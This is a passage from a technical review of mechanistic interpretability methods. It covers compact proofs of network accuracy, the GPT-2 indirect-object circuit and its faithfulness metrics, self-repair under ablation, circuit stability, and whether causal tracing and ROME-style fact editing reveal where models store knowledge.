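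This account also explains a result that the matrix account did not. Chughtai and colleagues found that networks learn one representation with 4×4 matrices much more often than another with matrices of the same size. The first needs a set of at least 5 points and therefore 25 neurons, while the second needs 10 points and 100 neurons. Wu and colleagues found that, across all the representations, the smaller this minimum set is, the more often networks learn the representation. Wu and colleagues already knew how often networks learn each one, but the match is still good evidence because they had not designed the account to explain those frequencies.

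Cosets may also help explain modular addition. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that all the networks it studied approximate the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, a number from 0 to 11 is determined by its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. For example, only 7 leaves remainders of 1 and 3. Numbers that leave the same remainder form a coset, as 3, 7 and 11 do because they all leave 3 after division by 4. A prime modulus such as 59 has no exact cosets of this kind, but a wave can be high on numbers that are almost evenly spaced, which form an approximate coset. At this level of abstraction, clocks, pizzas and coset circuits can all be versions of one algorithm. This more general description fits more networks but gives less detail about what any one of them computes.

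*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) studies how training produces representations. Such a theory can explain why they appear in the weights of networks trained on different groups. But both sides already accepted that they appear there, and disagreed about how the network uses them.

### Proofs as a test of understanding

Wu and colleagues compared the accounts using a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The method is based on the idea that someone who understands a network should be able to guarantee its accuracy without testing every input. A program called a verifier takes the network's weights and a proposed account of them, and calculates a lower bound on the network's accuracy. This bound must hold even if the account is wrong. A record of the verifier's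 steps, together with a mathematical argument that they are sound, forms a proof. The proof is compact if it takes much less computation than testing every input.

A better account can shorten the proof by showing that the network handles many inputs in the same way, so that one check covers them all. It can also give a tighter bound, meaning a guarantee closer to the true accuracy. The verifier has to assume that any unexplained part of the network behaves in the worst possible way, so explaining more of the network reduces these assumptions. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a measure of both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation.

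Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks find the largest number by attending more to larger numbers and copying what they attend to.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tests every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Uses part of the account | 34 million | 95.31% |
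| Uses more of the account | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third is even shorter, but it relies on parts of the account that match the weights less exactly, so its guarantee is weaker.

For group multiplication, Wu and colleagues build an idealised network that follows the proposed account exactly. They calculate how far ahead it puts the correct answer and the most that the real network can differ from it. If the correct answer always leads by 5 logits in the idealised network, and on 90% of inputs the differences can reduce this lead by at most 3, the real network must be right on at least 90% of inputs. Under their own account, the correct answer has the same lead in the idealised network for every pair of shuffles, so they have to run that network only once.

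Wu and colleagues tested 100 networks trained on the shuffles of five cards. Trying every input took 2.20 seconds on average and confirmed an average accuracy of 100%. The proof based on their own account took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 50.4% on average. The guarantee was near 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. The proof based on cosets guaranteed 0% for every network. They also report that they could get no useful guarantee from the matrix account, which does not specify how the ReLU neurons carry out the multiplication.

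A guarantee of 0% doesn't refute the coset account. The account leaves many of the network's numbers unspecified, so the verifier had to use worst-case assumptions about them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of these assumptions may have been more pessimistic than necessary. They regard a tight bound as strong evidence for an account, but a poor bound as only weak evidence against one.

Inspection showed that many of the networks with poor guarantees did not fit the paper's own account. In some, the direction that should have been the same for every neuron varied, and others lacked neurons for some pairs of points. The average guarantee was 91.7% in the 55 networks without these faults. All 100 networks were almost perfectly accurate, so their accuracy did not show that the account applied to only about half of them.

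Compact proofs will be difficult to extend to language models. The main obstacle, according to Gross and colleagues, is small errors with no apparent structure. If 100 parts of a network each add an unexplained error of up to 0.1 logits, the errors will usually partly cancel and might total about 1 logit. A proof that can't rule out the worst case must allow for 10 logits, which may exceed the correct answer's lead. The problem grows with the number of parts, and Gross and colleagues already met it in transformers with one attention head and no MLP. A proof of accuracy also needs an exact definition of the correct answer, which exists for arithmetic but not for most uses of language.

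## The circuit for choosing a name in GPT-2

Researchers have not yet applied compact proofs to language models, so they test claims about these models mainly by patching and ablation. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used both to explain how GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the obvious wrong answer is "John", the subject. The model gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of cases, and the difference averages 3.56 across all cases.

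### The proposed circuit

Three steps are enough to solve the task:

1. Find all the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that appears twice (John).
3. Output the remaining name (Mary).

Wang and colleagues claim that GPT-2 small carries out these steps with 26 of its 144 attention heads, which they sort into seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Proposed job |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
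| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about each word to the position of the next word |
| Induction heads | 4 | Use that information to locate the first "John" by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Move the result to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
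| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

They found these groups by working backwards from the answer. For comparison, they used prompts with the same wording but three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the shop, Naomi gave a drink to", which have no single right answer. Patching in a head's output from such a prompt normally changes everything that comes after it. The researchers therefore introduced path patching, which changes only what a head sends to one chosen destination and holds the other heads at their original values. If patching the path from a head to the logits makes "Mary" less likely, that head affects the answer directly and not just through other heads.

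Three heads near the end of the model, called name movers, had the largest helpful effect and attended mostly to the indirect object. To check what these heads do with a name, the researchers passed names directly through the heads' weights. The same name's logit was among the five highest more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Wang and colleagues then patched the paths into the name movers' queries, which determine where those heads attend. Four heads had larger effects than the rest, and patching them made the name movers attend more to the first "John". The researchers called them S-inhibition heads (S for subject). These heads might pass on the name to avoid or the position to avoid, so the researchers patched in their outputs from prompts in which the name, the position or both were reversed.

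| Position information | Name information | Logit of "Mary" minus "John" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 3.55 |
| Original | Swapped | 1.77 |
| Swapped | Original | −0.99 |
| Swapped | Swapped | −3.16 |

The results are close to a simple sum, 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name, where each term is 1 for original information and −1 for swapped information. With both swapped, the sum predicts −3.30, and the model did favour "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". This is much better evidence about what the heads do than a drop in performance would be, because it shows that they carry both kinds of information and that position matters more. (Others have tried to isolate the position signal by swapping learned directions within the activations, which can mislead.)

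The position signal seems to come from the duplicate token and induction heads. Patching them from prompts with the names in different positions lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Patching them from prompts with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect.

The account also predicts that if the model detects repeated names, it should make more mistakes when both names appear twice. To test this, the researchers added a second mention of the indirect object, such as "Mary had a good day", before the sentence in which John gives something away. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" instead left the error rate at 0.4%, so the longer text was not the cause. The result supports step 2, but any mechanism that relies on repetition would produce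 it, whichever heads were involved. The three steps are also incomplete, since they would discard both names here and leave nothing to output, yet the model still ranked the right name higher about three quarters of the time.

The circuit contains no MLPs because Wang and colleagues left all of them running. When they removed every MLP after the first, the model favoured "John" by 1.1 logits. The MLPs therefore matter for this task, but the account doesn't explain what they do.

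### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To score the circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside it. Let F be the average logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. If M is the full model and C the circuit, then

faithfulness = F(C) ÷ F(M) × 100%

The full model's F was 3.56 and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, at 3.10, so the circuit's faithfulness was 3.10 ÷ 3.56, or 87%.

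A faithful circuit may still leave out half of the mechanism, as in the small network where unit A or unit B alone was enough. To detect such an omission, a researcher can remove the same set of heads, K, from both the circuit and the full model and compare what remains:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

Suppose a model has two pathways that can each produce a logit difference of 3.5 alone, and a researcher has found only one. If she removes that pathway from both her circuit and the model, nothing remains of the circuit, but the model still produces a logit difference of 3.5. A complete circuit should score close to the model no matter which of the circuit's components she removes from both.

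The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so the researchers tested only a sample. Removing random sets or whole groups of heads produced small gaps between the circuit and the full model. But when they built sets one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers could not explain why removing them affected the circuit and the model so differently. They acknowledge that the circuit failed this test, which was the hardest.

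Minimality requires that, for each head in the circuit, there is some set K of other heads such that removing the head along with K changes the circuit's performance compared with removing K alone. One S-inhibition head passes easily. Removing the other three left the circuit with a logit difference of 0.92, and removing this head too lowered it to 0.24. Two of the backup heads barely pass, since removing either lowered the difference only from 0.45 to 0.41, a drop of about 1% of the full model's logit difference. The researchers could choose a different K for each head, which makes the test easier to pass.

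The researchers compared their circuit with a simpler one of 13 heads, which had no backup or negative heads. The simpler circuit's F was within 0.1 of the full model's, making it about 97% faithful, compared with 87% for the larger circuit. By faithfulness alone, the simpler circuit would look better, even though it leaves out two heads that clearly push against the right answer. It did poorly on the completeness test, because removing random sets or whole groups of heads damaged it much more than it damaged the model. The most damaging sets, however, produced similarly large gaps between each circuit and the model.

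### Why ablation is hard to read

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they removed all three name movers from the full model to check for others they had missed. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads started copying the name. A researcher relying on this ablation alone would conclude that the name movers hardly matter, although in the intact model they contribute more to the right answer than any other heads.

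Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure this kind of compensation, which they call self-repair, by comparing a head's direct effect with how much removing the head lowers the right answer's logit. The direct effect is the amount the head itself adds to that logit, not counting its influence on later parts of the network. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, changes in later parts have made up the other 0.3.

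Self-repair is common in other models too. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed attention layers one at a time from a model with 7 billion weights as it completed 1,209 factual statements. The effect was strongest when a middle layer was removed, with later layers restoring about 70% of the lost logits. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backup heads result from dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require it, though dropout may still contribute in GPT-2.

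Rushing and Nanda removed single heads while models processed ordinary text and found self-repair for many heads in later layers, across several model families. The amount of self-repair varied greatly between tokens. Removing a head that had supported the correct token sometimes raised that token's logit.

#### What lies behind self-repair

Part of the compensation happens because some components lower the logit of the answer that others raise. *Copy Suppression* (2023) replaced the input that GPT-2's negative name movers receive from the name movers with activations from the three-name prompts. The negative heads, which had attended mainly to "Mary", then attended almost equally to both names. Removing the name movers therefore also removes much of the negative heads' suppression of "Mary". In an example from Rushing and Nanda, one component adds 1 to a logit and a later one subtracts 0.7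 in response. Removing the first component also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

Another part of self-repair comes from normalization. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 10, of which one head contributes 0.5. If removing that head makes the remaining 9.5 grow by 2%, the logit becomes 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other part of the model has compensated for the missing head. Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate is that this effect accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair.

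The backup heads may be ordinary name movers that stay inactive in these particular sentences because earlier heads have already moved the name. Rushing and Nanda report that on more varied text, these heads sometimes move names even when no heads have been removed. They also start to do so when they receive the input that the name movers normally get.

A small effect is therefore weak evidence that a part is unused. A large effect is better evidence that the model depends on a part, but it doesn't show what the part does. Removing only the first MLP made GPT-2 rank the wrong name above the right one. That MLP might help to choose between names, or it might process every word in a way that all later layers need, and the ablation would give the same result in both cases.

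Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is less of a problem for finding circuits than these examples suggest. Finding a circuit only requires deciding whether each part matters, and a few parts usually matter far more than the rest. Self-repair could halve a very large effect without hiding it. But a head near the cutoff could be misclassified, and self-repair can be nearly complete on narrow tasks, as it was for the name movers.

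### How the replacement value changes the question

The three common replacement values remove different information. Zero ablation removes everything the head contributes, including anything that is the same for every prompt. Mean ablation uses the head's average value over a set of prompts, so it removes only what varies among them. Wang and colleagues averaged over the three-name prompts, so an ablated head could still contribute information that the next word should be a name, but not which name. Resampled ablation uses the head's value from one other prompt, which also preserves what the prompts have in common but adds whatever is specific to the other prompt.

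Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show the difference with a model that names which of three sports a famous athlete plays. When they replaced all of its activations with means, it was right about a third of the time, as if it were guessing. It was never right when they used activations from prompts about athletes in a different sport, because those activations pointed to a wrong answer.

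Zero ablation also disturbs a model most. Rushing and Nanda examined one head on the tokens where it mattered most. The rescaling described above boosted the remaining logits on 100% of those tokens under zero ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 90.66% under resampling.

The right replacement value depends on the researcher's purpose. Miller and colleagues point out that researchers should use zero ablation if they want the circuit to include the decision to output a name at all, and mean ablation if they take that decision for granted. In a tiny transformer whose algorithm they knew in advance, one connection carried only the positions of the characters. That connection was necessary under zero ablation but not under resampling, because positions are the same in every prompt.

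#### How far the score moves

Miller and colleagues also list other choices, such as whether to ablate whole heads or single connections, and whether to do so at every word or only at particular ones. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices. They then retested the name circuit, which they describe as the most studied circuit in a language model. Wang and colleagues had specified the circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating connections at the specified words should match that specification best. The median score was then well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Ablating with resampled values gave lower scores than ablating with means, and ablating at every word also lowered the scores. Across all combinations of these choices, scores ranged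 from below 0% to above 100%.

The circuit's score also depends on the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 5 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 4 and 2. Averaging the differences first gives 3 for both, so the circuit scores 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 80% and 200%, which average 140%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and the other order would have given them a substantially higher score.

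An average can also hide failures on individual prompts. Miller and colleagues found a few prompts on which the circuit scored tens of thousands of per cent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that such extreme scores are mostly harmless. The score divides by the full model's effect, so it becomes huge when that effect is close to zero. A circuit that produces 0.6 where the model produces 0.1 scores 600%, while one that produces 5.5 where the model produces 5 scores 110%, although both are wrong by 0.5. This explains the extremes well, but it is less clear that it explains the ordinary variation. Even the middle half of Miller and colleagues' scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points.

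In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit has any unnecessary parts. They applied the tests to six published circuits. The circuits built into a model by hand met these requirements, while those discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees. The tests evaluate a given circuit, so they don't show whether the same search would find it again using different data.

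### New samples from the same task

Most researchers now find circuits automatically. A program scores each connection by how much it affects the answer on each prompt, averages the scores over a dataset, and keeps the connections with the highest averages. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) studied how much the resulting circuit depends on the dataset, using GPT-2 small and two Llama models on the name task, subject-verb agreement, and a task of choosing a later year.

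In GPT-2, a connection's exact effect varied between prompts, with a standard deviation often close to half the average. The quick approximations used in larger models were noisier, with a standard deviation that often exceeded the average. The researchers then repeated the whole search on altered datasets and measured the overlap between the resulting circuits (the number of shared connections divided by the number found in either circuit).

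| How the data changed | Average overlap | Share of answers that differed from the full model's |
|---|---|---|
| Same examples, drawn again with replacement | 0.56 | 44% |
| New examples from the same generator | 0.79 | 30% |
| Reworded prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Reusing the old examples changed the circuit most. Drawing with replacement repeats some examples and leaves out about a third, so it is like working with a smaller dataset. The last row excludes subject-verb agreement, which had no reworded examples, so it isn't strictly comparable with the other rows.

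Changing the search settings could have an even larger effect. On the name task in one Llama model, two circuits found with different settings overlapped by only 0.07. But these circuits were small, with nine and six connections, and shared one of them. They also gave a different answer from the full model on 69% of prompts, so their low overlap is weak evidence about whether circuits that match the model better would also differ.

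Méloux and colleagues stress that instability does not prove that several explanations are equally valid, as several were for the XOR network. Some of the instability may come from small samples or poor approximations, and better methods could reduce it. The standard method measures how sensitive the answer is to a connection at several points between the corrupted and the clean prompt, and weights them equally. Wu and colleagues give more weight to the points where the activation changes most. With their method, circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much as with the standard one, and often more.

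#### Guaranteed stability

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, go further and guarantee that part of the result won't change. Their method deletes examples from the dataset at random, searches for a circuit in what is left, and repeats this many times. It includes a component that appears in more than a share τ of the circuits, excludes one that is absent from more than that share, and makes no decision about the rest. With high confidence, each decision then stays the same for any dataset that differs from the original by at most r added, removed or replaced examples, where

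r = log(1.5 − τ) ÷ log(probability of deleting each example), rounded down

If τ is 0.95 and each example has a 90% chance of deletion, r is 5. If the chance is only 50%, r is 0 and the guarantee is not useful. Protecting against a few changes therefore requires searching on very small parts of the dataset.

Anani and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small with the name task and two others. Its circuits had up to 80% fewer connections than ordinary ones and were at least as accurate. But the method guarantees only that a circuit is stable, not that it is correct. If a search method made the same mistake on every sample, the mistake would go undetected.

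### New ways of wording the task

Some differences between circuits may reflect real differences in what the model does. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each prompt and compared the circuits across prompt templates. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with circuits that overlapped considerably within each group and hardly at all between groups. Wu and colleagues conclude that a single circuit for a whole task may be impossible to find, since people can express a task in countless ways.

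In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether a circuit found with one version of a task still works on another. For the name task, the versions included sentences with three people instead of two. They ran the test on GPT-2 small and on larger Llama and Qwen models.

| | Pairs of versions | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
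|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name task | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| All four tasks | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

If transfer works in only one direction, one mechanism might include the other, so the pairs that fail in both directions are the best evidence for different mechanisms. Even these failures might partly reflect an unlucky search, because the researchers allowed for chance variation in the test prompts but not for the possibility that another sample of the same version would have led them to a different circuit.

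Rai and colleagues also showed that faithfulness doesn't reveal whether a circuit mixes several mechanisms. In a Llama model, a circuit for addition scored −0.17 on a task about which object is in which box, where 1 is a perfect match, and a circuit for the box task scored only 0.12 on addition. Yet a single circuit found on a mixture of both kinds of prompt scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Someone who treated the mixture as one task would have had a faithful circuit and no sign that it contained two mechanisms. The researchers therefore suggest grouping prompts by which connections matter for them, then searching for a circuit in each group.

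#### Many circuits, one mechanism

Two circuits can also look different when they perform the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied a copying task in which a sequence such as "A B C D" appears, "A B C" appears again later, and the model should output "D". They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. They found 75 circuits across five models, and the circuits for rare tokens had different connections from those for common tokens.

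Connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa, whereas circuits that represented different mechanisms should each work best on their own kind of token. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance. Swapping internal states between prompts with rare and common tokens did not break the computation either. Several connections can do the same job, so a search that removes them one at a time may keep a different one in each run.

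This negative result could mean that the tests were too weak. To check, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue in the prompt. Ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different components in six of these networks, and the tests detected the difference in all six. The tests could still miss differences at particular word positions, or between features inside a single component.

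A circuit's score also depends on how researchers test it. If a circuit includes 2 of a head's 30 outgoing connections, a common testing shortcut leaves all 30 intact. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the chosen connections. For the name circuit, however, Miller and colleagues had found that testing single connections raised the score. Because the difference can go either way, no fixed correction would make results from the two kinds of test comparable.

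These findings fit those of Rai and colleagues, who changed the wording or complexity of the task, not just its vocabulary. Their results also suggest that the overlap between two circuits is a poor guide to whether they share a mechanism. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs of circuits that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way. A different list of connections for the name task would therefore be weak evidence of a second mechanism. However, the four pairs of versions whose circuits failed to transfer in either direction are still evidence against a single circuit for every way of asking the question.

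## Stored facts: locating them and editing them

The prompts in the name task contain both possible answers, but "The Space Needle is in the city of" does not contain "Seattle", so a model that completes this sentence correctly must have the fact in its weights. Researchers have tried to find out where the fact is stored by editing the weights in one place and checking whether the answer changes. If an edit to one layer makes the model say "Paris", that does not by itself show that the layer held the fact.

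### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used causal tracing, a form of denoising, to look for stored facts. For the corrupted run, they kept the same prompt but added random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", so that the model could no longer identify the subject. They then restored the clean state at one token and one layer at a time, and measured how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

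In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. If restoring some state raised the probability to 46.2% (an invented figure), that state would have a tracing effect of one half.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts through the 48-layer GPT-2 XL. Adding noise to the subject's token embeddings lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the original state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered up to 1.6. Restoring a state in the lowest layers no longer helped when the researchers held the later MLPs at their noisy values, but it still helped when they held attention at its noisy values instead.

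From this, the researchers proposed that MLPs in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and add what the model knows about it, which attention later copies to the end of the sentence. The tracing results support this account only at a coarse scale, because a single MLP has little effect and the researchers had to restore about ten neighbouring layers at a time. Restoring activations can also show where information passes through the model, but not which weights supplied it.

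### Rewriting one layer

Meng and colleagues developed rank-one model editing (ROME) to test the proposal on the weights. The last step of an MLP multiplies a list of numbers, the key, by a weight matrix W to produce another list, the value. (These are not the keys and values of attention.) ROME treats W as a memory in which the key identifies the subject and the value encodes facts about it.

Suppose the Space Needle has the key (1, 0) and the Louvre has the key (0, 1), while the value (3, 0) leads to "Seattle" and (0, 3) leads to "Paris". A matrix with the columns (3, 0) and (0, 3) maps both keys to the right values. Changing the first column to (0, 3) changes the Space Needle's answer to "Paris" without affecting the Louvre's. But real keys overlap, and for a third landmark with the key (0.6, 0.8), the same edit would change the value from (1.8, 2.4) to (0, 4.2), and perhaps change the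 answer too.

ROME limits this kind of damage with the update

W_new = W + (v − Wk) uᵀ ÷ (uᵀk), where u = C⁻¹k

Here k is the subject's key, v is the new value, and C summarises which keys occur in ordinary text. The added term is a column multiplied by a row, called a rank-one matrix. Multiplying W_new by k gives exactly v. ROME finds v by searching for an MLP output that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing the model's general description of the subject.

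Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false facts. After editing, GPT-2 XL gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% of cases with reworded prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, it gave the true answer a higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model also described him as a physician in other sentences.

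They also tried the edit at different layers and tokens. It worked best at the subject's last token, and it generalized best to reworded prompts around layer 18, within the region that tracing had picked out. They took this to confirm that the middle-layer MLPs store the facts. Others still draw this conclusion. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), for example, counts editing studies as strong evidence that MLPs store facts.

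### Does tracing predict which edits work?

Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts, which can match even when the results for individual facts don't. Suppose edits work best at layer 6 for every fact, while tracing peaks anywhere from layer 3 to layer 9, depending on the fact. Both averages could peak at layer 6, but tracing a fact would not help decide where to edit it.

Hase and colleagues therefore compared tracing with editing fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, already completed correctly. They edited each fact at nine layers and compared the success of each edit with that fact's tracing effect at the same layer. If tracing finds where the model stores a fact, and edits work by changing what it stores there, larger tracing effects should go with more successful edits.

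The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. Many facts traced mainly to layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet editing layer 6 succeeded almost every time. The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in success they could predict from the choice of layer, from the tracing effect, and from both together.

| Information used | Variation explained, original prompt | Variation explained, reworded prompts |
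|---|---|---|
| Layer edited | 94.7% | 27.9% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| Both | 94.8% | 30.3% |

On the original prompt, the average success score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing may have had little left to predict. The choice of layer may matter there mainly because the last one is a bad choice. Success on reworded prompts left far more variation to explain, but tracing explained only 2.4 additional points.

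Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing explained at most 3.2 percentage points more of the variation in editing success on the original prompt. The maximum came from a task they designed to resemble tracing, in which the edit had to make the model answer correctly despite noise on the subject. Results were similar for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, so the mismatch does not arise only because most facts are spread across layers.

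Later work suggests why tracing individual facts helps so little. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, searched for the best layer for each fact by trial and error. On CounterFact in GPT-2 XL, editing each fact at its own best layer succeeded 100% of the time, and editing them all at one fixed layer succeeded 98.7% of the time, so even a perfect choice of layer for each fact could add only 1.3 points. On another dataset the gap was 6.4 points. Layers chosen by averaged tracing worked better than random ones, but usually worse than layers chosen by a gradient-based method.

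Tracing can therefore help to choose a region of a model, and many researchers use it this way. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. Tracing pointed to the same early-to-middle MLPs as in ordinary models, and the best layers for editing overlapped with that region but did not match it exactly. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that layers with larger tracing effects also gave better edits. That paper compares average effects, so its result does not conflict with the fact-by-fact results from GPT-J.

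Tracing may place the same fact in different layers depending on how the prompt is worded. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced a model's knowledge of where the Eiffel Tower is to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", but to layers 12 and 20 with two other wordings. If the model stores this fact in one layer, at least two of those results are wrong.

### The missing premise

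The inference from a successful edit to a location has this form:

1. If the model stores a fact in layer L, a suitable edit to L will change its answer.
2. A suitable edit to L changed its answer.
3. So the model stores the fact in L.

This is again affirming the consequent. The conclusion would follow if we added the premise that an edit changes the answer *only* if it alters the place where the model stores the fact. The GPT-J results are strong evidence against that premise, because edits succeeded at nearly every layer tested. Someone could keep the premise by saying the model stores every fact in all those layers, but then no single layer would be the location.

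The edit would be good evidence even on the weaker premise that edits rarely succeed in the wrong place. But if edits succeed 99% of the time where the model stores the fact and 96% of the time elsewhere, the likelihood ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.96, or about 1.03. A successful edit is then almost no evidence of where the fact is stored.

An edit can succeed in the wrong place because it can override a fact without replacing it. For example, if a program looks up a landmark's city in a table and prints it, a programmer could add a line just before the printing step that changes "Seattle" to "Paris" whenever the landmark is the Space Needle. The program would then print "Paris" for the Space Needle, but the table would still contain "Seattle". Hase and colleagues suggest that ROME may do something similar. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a large enough addition at one layer could outweigh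 the contributions of several others. ROME's search for a new value also accepts any output that produces the desired answer, even if the model would never represent a fact that way.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show that a successful edit can mislead even when it comes with a control. In a model with 1,024 attention heads, they used probes to choose the 16 whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a simple "truthful" direction to these heads made the model's answers more truthful, while doing the same to random heads often had no noticeable effect. The difference looks like good evidence that the chosen heads are special.

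But the simple direction was a poor edit, especially for heads where the probes performed poorly. Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best edit for each set of heads. Editing the 16 chosen heads this way worked about as well as adjusting all the heads, but editing 16 random heads often did too. They also tested 24 random heads one at a time and found five that were each as effective alone, none of which the probes had picked out. A fair control therefore has to optimise the edit at other locations as carefully as at the proposed one.

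These results don't refute the proposal that middle-layer MLPs retrieve facts, because the tracing evidence for it does not depend on editing. Hase and colleagues themselves think that tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing is used to find where a running model carries information about the fact, and editing to find where changing the weights can alter the answer. Their results do undermine using successful edits to confirm where a fact is stored, and using tracing to choose which layer to edit for each fact. They cannot settle where the model stores the facts, since nobody knows the true locations. For the same reason, *LACUNA* (2026) argues that checking one localisation method against another is circular, because it measures only whether they agree.

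### Is the old fact still there?

Overriding a fact and replacing it have different consequences. If another part of the imaginary program also reads the table, it will still find "Seattle" after the override, but not after someone corrects the table. Researchers can look for the same difference in a language model by giving it new tasks that depend on the edited fact.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, edited models to say that the French actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was English, then asked them to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". After editing with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that edits several layers, Llama-3-8B gave the new answer to 98.2% of ordinary prompts on a version of CounterFact, but also to 69.4% of the negated ones. One reason may be that the edit acts at the name "Darrieux". The model processes text from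 left to right, so its state there is the same whether the next words are "is" or "is not", and the edit inserts the same value in both cases.

The size of the problem varied. On another dataset, the figures were 77.5% and 6.2%. Unedited models may also handle "not" badly, so the edit may not have caused every wrong completion. A different test avoids negation by asking the model whether statements are true or false. An edited Qwen model gave the new answer to 93.4% of the CounterFact prompts but judged only 37.3% of the corresponding statements correctly. The edit had made a particular completion likely without making the model treat the statement as true.

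Edited models can also return to the old answer. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) put text about the old answer before the prompt. With one editing method, Llama-3-8B gave the new answer to every ordinary prompt but reverted in 72.5% of cases when a Wikipedia summary of the old answer came first. They had selected prompts that could cause reversions, so this is not the rate for prompts in general. In the early layers, the new answer still ranked above the old one at the subject's last token, and the old answer came back through attention heads in later layers. Xie and colleagues conclude that these heads contain the original knowledge. That would fit the edit overriding the old fact rather than erasing it, but the added text is about the old answer, so the heads may partly be copying it from the prompt.

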